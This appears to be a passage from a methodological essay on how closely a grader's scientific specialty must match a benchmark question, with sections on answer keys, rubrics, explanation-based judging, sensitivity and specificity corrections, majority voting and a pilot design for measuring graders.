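Almost all the gaps measured so far are in how accurately people answer questions. They don't apply directly to grading, because a grader may have an answer key, a rubric (a list of points to award) or a worked explanation. How closely her specialty must match the question depends largely on which of these, if any, she has. A scientist who would get two-thirds of GPQA's questions wrong might grade them almost perfectly with a reliable key, but might do little better than a coin toss without one.

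### Grading with a key or a rubric

The palladium chemist will get the dysprosium question wrong if she trusts the undergraduate rule. But if the answer key gives 10.6 Bohr magnetons, she needs only seconds to accept an answer of 10.65 or reject one of 5.9.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from GPQA Diamond questions and collected free-form answers from four language models. Two members of the team, which is based at AI research institutes, graded all 792 answers against the key. Each grader spent about five minutes on a question and its four answers, with web search and a calculator. Recent language models given the same key agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. An evaluator with a good key may therefore not need to hire a scientist to grade short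 answers.

The key did not work for every question. Both graders judged only 126 of the 198 questions to be specific enough to answer without the options and sure to have a single right answer. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a question meets these criteria sometimes takes subject expertise. An outsider with a key will tend to reject correct answers that differ from the listed one, and will follow a wrong key where a specialist might object.

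In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering graded a model's answers to mathematics problems against reference answers. Their verdicts matched those of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the problem set. This suggests that even grading against an answer key leaves some room for error, though the agreement rate doesn't measure the students' accuracy, because GPT-4o mini also makes mistakes.

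Long answers leave much more to the grader's judgment. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders independently scored the same ten answers to business cases against the same reference solutions. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. The sample is tiny and business cases are more subjective than chemistry, but these graders were clearly not interchangeable, even with a reference solution.

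A detailed marking scheme should help, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two domain experts graded 48 solutions to mathematics olympiad problems using the official scheme and a model solution, and they still had to meet to settle their disagreements. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) notes that human graders disagree especially on borderline or unconventional answers. A grader from another specialty is probably weakest on these answers, because she has to recognise a valid method that isn't in the answer key.

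### Judging an explanation without a key

Many research questions have no answer key, so the grader has only the system's own explanation to rely on. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well non-specialists judge answers in that situation. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each problem came with an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time, and participants earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Four of the five groups of participants also saw some kind of explanation.

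Palod and colleagues report sensitivity (the share of right answers accepted) and overall accuracy. Because half the answers were wrong, specificity (the share of wrong answers rejected) is twice the accuracy minus the sensitivity:

| What participants saw besides the answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
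| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

Explanations led people to accept more of the right answers but did little to improve specificity, the share of wrong answers they rejected. Each percentage comes from about 100 verdicts and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the differences in specificity could all be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because overall accuracy was 60.4% both with those arguments and with the full reasoning. It is safer to conclude that specificity stayed near 50% whatever people read.

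These participants were novices, and trained scientists would surely do better on exam problems. A physicist grading a research-level chemistry answer might be in a similar position to the novices, but Palod and colleagues didn't test this. They also found that the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, seemed most useful to people who were familiar with a problem, while two-sided arguments helped most when people doubted they could solve it. So a worked derivation may be more useful to a scientist from a neighbouring subfield than to one from another field.

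Language models seem to have the same weakness when they grade. When Chandak and colleagues had two strong models grade without the answer key, more than 80% of the models' errors were wrong answers marked correct.

Earlier experiments also gave non-experts an opponent's argument to help them judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a short story they could not read. They chose correctly 74% of the time with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 84% of the time with two debaters arguing opposite sides. A scientist reading a fixed explanation outside her specialty would probably score lower, because these judges lacked a text rather than scientific training and could ask the debaters questions. The advantage of debate also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced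 the human debaters.

### How grading errors change a model's score

Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions, and a grader has sensitivity s and specificity t. She accepts s·a of the answers correctly. She also accepts a share 1 − t of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − a of the total. The score she reports is therefore

s·a + (1 − t)(1 − a)

which is the same as

(s + t − 1)·a + (1 − t)

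If a grader accepts a fraction s of correct answers and rejects a fraction t of wrong ones, her errors add a constant, 1 − t, to every model's score and multiply the difference between any two models' scores by s + t − 1. This factor is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who tosses a coin or accepts everything (s = 1, t = 0).

Take two invented models, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and two invented graders:

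| Grader | s | t | s + t − 1 | Score for the 80% model | Score for the 60% model | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Outsider | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 74% | 68% | 6 points |

Both of the outsider's scores look plausible, so an evaluator who sees only those would have no reason to doubt them. She underrates models that are right more than about 71% of the time and overrates weaker ones.

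The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. If the true scores of the two models are p₁ and p₂ as the grader reports them, the number of answers needed per model is proportional to

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The specialist needs about 110 answers from each model to detect the difference four times in five, and the outsider needs about 890, eight times as many. A perfect grader would need about 80. With Diamond's 198 questions, the specialist could reliably tell these models apart, but the outsider would succeed only about one time in four. These figures assume that the models answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all three graders would usually need fewer answers.

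If s and t are known, anyone can undo the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It simply solves the formula for a, where p is the reported score:

a = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

The outsider's 74% becomes 0.24/0.30, or 80% again. Lee and colleagues wrote this for language models used as graders, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

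An evaluator has to estimate s and t, and errors in those estimates matter most when the denominator is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. If an evaluator measured both graders on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the corrected score for the 80% model would have a margin of about 6 points either way with the specialist and about 31 points with the outsider, even if each graded an unlimited number of the model's answers.

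The correction also assumes that a grader judges every model equally well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made a similar assumption about an automatic judge of whether two reviewers had made similar comments. The team measured the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) on comments involving AI reviewers, but applied the correction to pairs of human reviewers as well. They described the assumption that the judge is equally accurate on human pairs as plausible but untested.

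This assumption could easily fail for science answers, because some models write more convincing wrong answers than others. Suppose the 60% model writes so fluently that the outsider catches only 30% of its errors, compared with half of the other model's. She would report 76% for the weaker model and 74% for the stronger one, and grading more answers would not fix that ranking. A specialist who caught 80% of the fluent model's errors and 90% of the other's would report 65% for the fluent model and still rank the two correctly.

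### When more graders help

Evaluators often have several people grade each answer and take the majority verdict. If each of three graders is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

Taking the majority vote of three of the invented outsiders raises sensitivity from 0.80 to about 0.90. Specificity stays at exactly 0.50, because the majority of three coin tosses is equally likely to go either way. The factor s + t − 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and even an unlimited number of outsiders would raise it only to 0.50, well below one specialist's 0.85.

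Three outsiders voting on each answer would need about 430 answers from each model to tell the two apart, while one outsider would need about 890. But the three would have to give about 1,290 verdicts per model. It's better to have each outsider grade different answers unless questions are scarce, in which case a majority vote makes more sense.

Voting helps most when each grader is right more often than not on both correct and wrong answers. Three graders who each have a specificity of 0.70 reach 0.78 by majority vote. At 0.42, the lowest specificity in the study by Palod and colleagues, three graders would catch only about 38% of wrong answers, fewer than one grader would alone.

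Shared misconceptions can also make a majority of outsiders worse than a single outsider at rejecting wrong answers. Suppose that 60% of a model's wrong answers rest on a plausible rule that most outsiders believe, and each outsider rejects only 20% of those answers but 95% of the other wrong ones. Her average specificity is still 0.50, but a majority of three would have a specificity of 0.46, and adding more outsiders would lower it towards 0.40. This could easily happen with the dysprosium question, where a fluent solution that uses the undergraduate rule and arrives at 5.9 would probably convince three organic chemists as readily as one.

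This is consistent with the ChemExplain results, in which the most popular answer among eight chemists was almost always the keyed one. Wrong answers rarely won the vote because the chemists' mistakes were split among three wrong options. A grader can only accept or reject an answer, so everyone who misjudges a wrong answer makes the same mistake.

Averaging can still help if people's errors are mostly random. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, found that pairs of lay raters agreed only weakly (0.08 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the average lay rating agreed better with the average expert rating (0.41 to 0.53). The raters judged tone and helpfulness, so these results are a poor guide to whether lay people could catch an error in a reaction mechanism.

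A language model used as an extra grader may be less independent than it appears. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that lay users agreed with a model judge 80% of the time in dietetics and mental health, more often than subject experts did. If the model accepts the same wrong answers as outsiders, its vote would mostly confirm their mistakes.

For the same reason, agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are accurate. Three organic chemists who trust the same wrong rule will agree on the wrong grade. It is still useful for developers to report their graders' qualifications and give some indication of how well the graders agreed, as McCaslin and colleagues ask.

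### How SciPredict and FrontierScience used specialists

SciPredict and FrontierScience both rely on specialists, but mostly to write and check questions rather than to grade each answer.

Sehwag and colleagues chose people for SciPredict's human baseline by comparing each person's specialty with the test's 33 subfields. Some matches were closer than others. The people who answered the inorganic chemistry questions listed three backgrounds, all in chemistry, while those who answered the ten cell biology questions listed 22, including software engineering. If one person answered each question, as seems likely from the scores, some people must have listed several specialties. The person who listed zoology under organic chemistry may also have known some chemistry, so the matching may have been better than the labels suggest.

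No human specialist had to grade the models' answers. Multiple-choice answers can be marked automatically, and experts had set an acceptable range for each numerical answer. For written predictions, experts wrote rubrics and Gemini 3 Pro applied them. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 did not significantly change the scores, so the two models applied the rubrics similarly, but a specialist might still have disagreed with them. Experts spent 7,380 hours building the test, or about 18 hours per question.

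The Research part of *FrontierScience* works in a similar way. Forty-five scientists wrote questions in their own research areas, each with a solution and a 10-point rubric. At least two other experts reviewed every question, and another group checked the whole set. The test's Olympiad questions, which have short answers, needed only one independent review before the final check. When a writer and a reviewer could not agree, the team discarded the question. The paper calls the reviewers domain experts and generally uses "domain" for physics, chemistry or biology as a whole, so their expertise may have matched the questions no more closely than in GPQA.

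GPT-5 then scores the answers against the rubrics. One sample question is about altering the nitrogen bridges in phthalocyanines, a family of dyes. An answer earns a point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all the bridges in one step and so gives little control over them. Any chemist could award that point by comparing the answer with the rubric. An answer earns another point for correctly explaining how the compound's magnetic resonance signals relate to its electronic structure, or half a point for describing the pattern of signals without clearly connecting it to that structure. If the answer explains this in different terms from the rubric, an organic chemist who works on something else may not be able to tell whether it deserves the full point.

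An answer counts as correct only if it scores at least 7, so half a point can decide the outcome. The paper reports that models and humans using the rubric did not differ meaningfully in their judgements, but it also calls rubrics less objective than checking a number.

FrontierScience has no human baseline. It suggests that a baseline might require a consensus among people from each question's exact specialty, because the questions are so specialised.

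### A narrow match or a neighbouring specialist

The best argument for using a neighbouring specialist is that a good answer key removes most of the need for specialist knowledge. Even without a key, she can often check a derivation. For the question about the two quantum states, the palladium chemist can put the lifetimes into the formula, check the units and compare the result with the options without having studied quantum optics. An answer that gives its formula, its source and every intermediate value is easier for her to check than one that gives only a conclusion.

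A narrow requirement also has drawbacks. Few people may work on a given topic, and they may be expensive, busy or close colleagues of the question's writer. A close match also doesn't guarantee reliable grading. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, graders from the relevant occupation agreed only 71% of the time when they compared two pieces of work, even though each comparison took over an hour on average. If there were no ties and the graders made independent errors at the same rate, each would have picked the better piece about 82% of the time.

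But looking up the claims in an explanation doesn't always show whether the answer is right. On the question about the sugar with a neighbouring acetyl group, a wrong answer could invoke the anomeric effect, a real preference in sugar chemistry that often favours the opposite stereoisomer. The palladium chemist could confirm that the effect exists, and every sentence of the explanation might be true. To spot the error, she would have to know that the acetyl group usually matters more in this reaction. ChemExplain consists of questions like this, and its Expert A did far worse on them outside his own area. The SFBench specialists had similar trouble with claims from their own branch that were too narrow.

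The case for a narrow match is therefore strongest when there is no answer key and the answer depends on which of several true facts matters most. It is weak when the answer is a number or a structure with a reliable key, and a scientist from a neighbouring subfield should then be enough. Open-ended answers with a rubric fall in between. For those, it seems sensible for close specialists to write the rubric and for neighbouring ones to apply it, with the option to decline to grade any answer it doesn't clearly cover. The studies of grading with and without aids used different people and different questions, so they don't show how much accuracy a particular test would lose this way.

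### A pilot to measure the graders

An evaluator can find out how close the match must be by giving prospective graders answers already known to be right or wrong, some inside their subfield and some outside it, and counting how many of each they accept. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used a small version of this test to screen participants. Each candidate judged six AI-written solutions to mathematics problems and had to find the faulty step in any that were wrong. Candidates passed if they got the easiest problem right and at least four of the other five. Six items are enough to exclude people who can't follow the solutions at all, but about 9% of people guessing at random would have passed if they hadn't also had to find the faulty steps.

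Measuring specificity takes more wrong answers. If a grader rejects 70% of n wrong answers, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The margin of error is about 13 points with 50 wrong answers and about 6 points with 200. The pilot must also include right answers, or a grader who rejects everything would look perfect.

Testing one grader on 50 right and 50 wrong answers in her subfield, and the same number outside it, takes 200 answers. At 15 minutes each, that is 50 hours, or about $5,000 at the rate GPQA paid its experts. If the answers are short and she has an answer key, she could finish in an afternoon. If several graders share the work, the margins of error will be wider than the formula gives, because one person's verdicts tend to be right or wrong together.

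The design should avoid the problems of the earlier studies:

- Someone other than the grader should label each question as inside or outside her subfield, before she sees it. Expert A labelled his own questions, possibly after learning which ones he had got wrong.
- Graders from both subfields should mark the same answers. If palladium chemists and carbohydrate chemists each grade both topics, a difference in difficulty between the topics can't pass for an effect of specialty.
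- The wrong answers should be real errors by the kind of model under test. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) injected errors into solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, which makes the correct verdict certain. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own.
- Graders should have the same key, rubric, tools and time as in the real job, and no feedback until they finish.

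The error rate in real grading is hard to match in the pilot. Half the pilot answers are wrong, while a strong model may be wrong on only one answer in ten. Graders who rarely see an error may stop checking carefully, so their specificity could be lower in real grading than in the pilot. Mixing a few known wrong answers into the real grading would show whether this happens.

### What result justifies each requirement

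The factor s + t − 1 gives a reasonable basis for the decision, because the number of answers needed to compare two models grows roughly with one over its square. If close specialists score 0.85, graders who score 0.60 need about twice as many answers. Doubling the work is a sensible point at which to insist on a closer match, though an evaluator with cheap graders and plenty of questions could tolerate a larger drop. The requirement then depends on where a drop of at least 0.25 first appears:

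| Where the factor first drops by 0.25 or more | What to require |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Research training in any science |
| Between the question's field and other fields | Same field |
| Between the question's subfield and others in the field | Same subfield |
| Between the question's topic and others in the subfield | Same topic |

To use the whole table, a pilot needs graders at each of these distances. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers at each distance, the margin on a drop is about 0.19, and the pilot will detect a true drop of 0.25 about three times in four. Failing to detect a drop is not enough to justify a looser requirement, because an observed drop of 0.10 would still be compatible with a true drop of 0.25. Ruling that out would require either an observed drop below about 0.06 or more answers. About 180 right and 180 wrong answers at each distance would reduce the margin to 0.10.

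Evaluators should also look at specificity separately when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, for example when someone will act on the answer in a laboratory. A grader with s = 0.95 and t = 0.65 has the same factor as one with s = 0.65 and t = 0.95, but the first accepts seven times as many wrong answers.

If a pilot suggests that graders must work on the same topic as the question, very few people will qualify, and they may be more useful writing an answer key or rubric for others to apply than grading answers themselves. The evaluator could also avoid such narrow questions, as the SFBench team eventually did.
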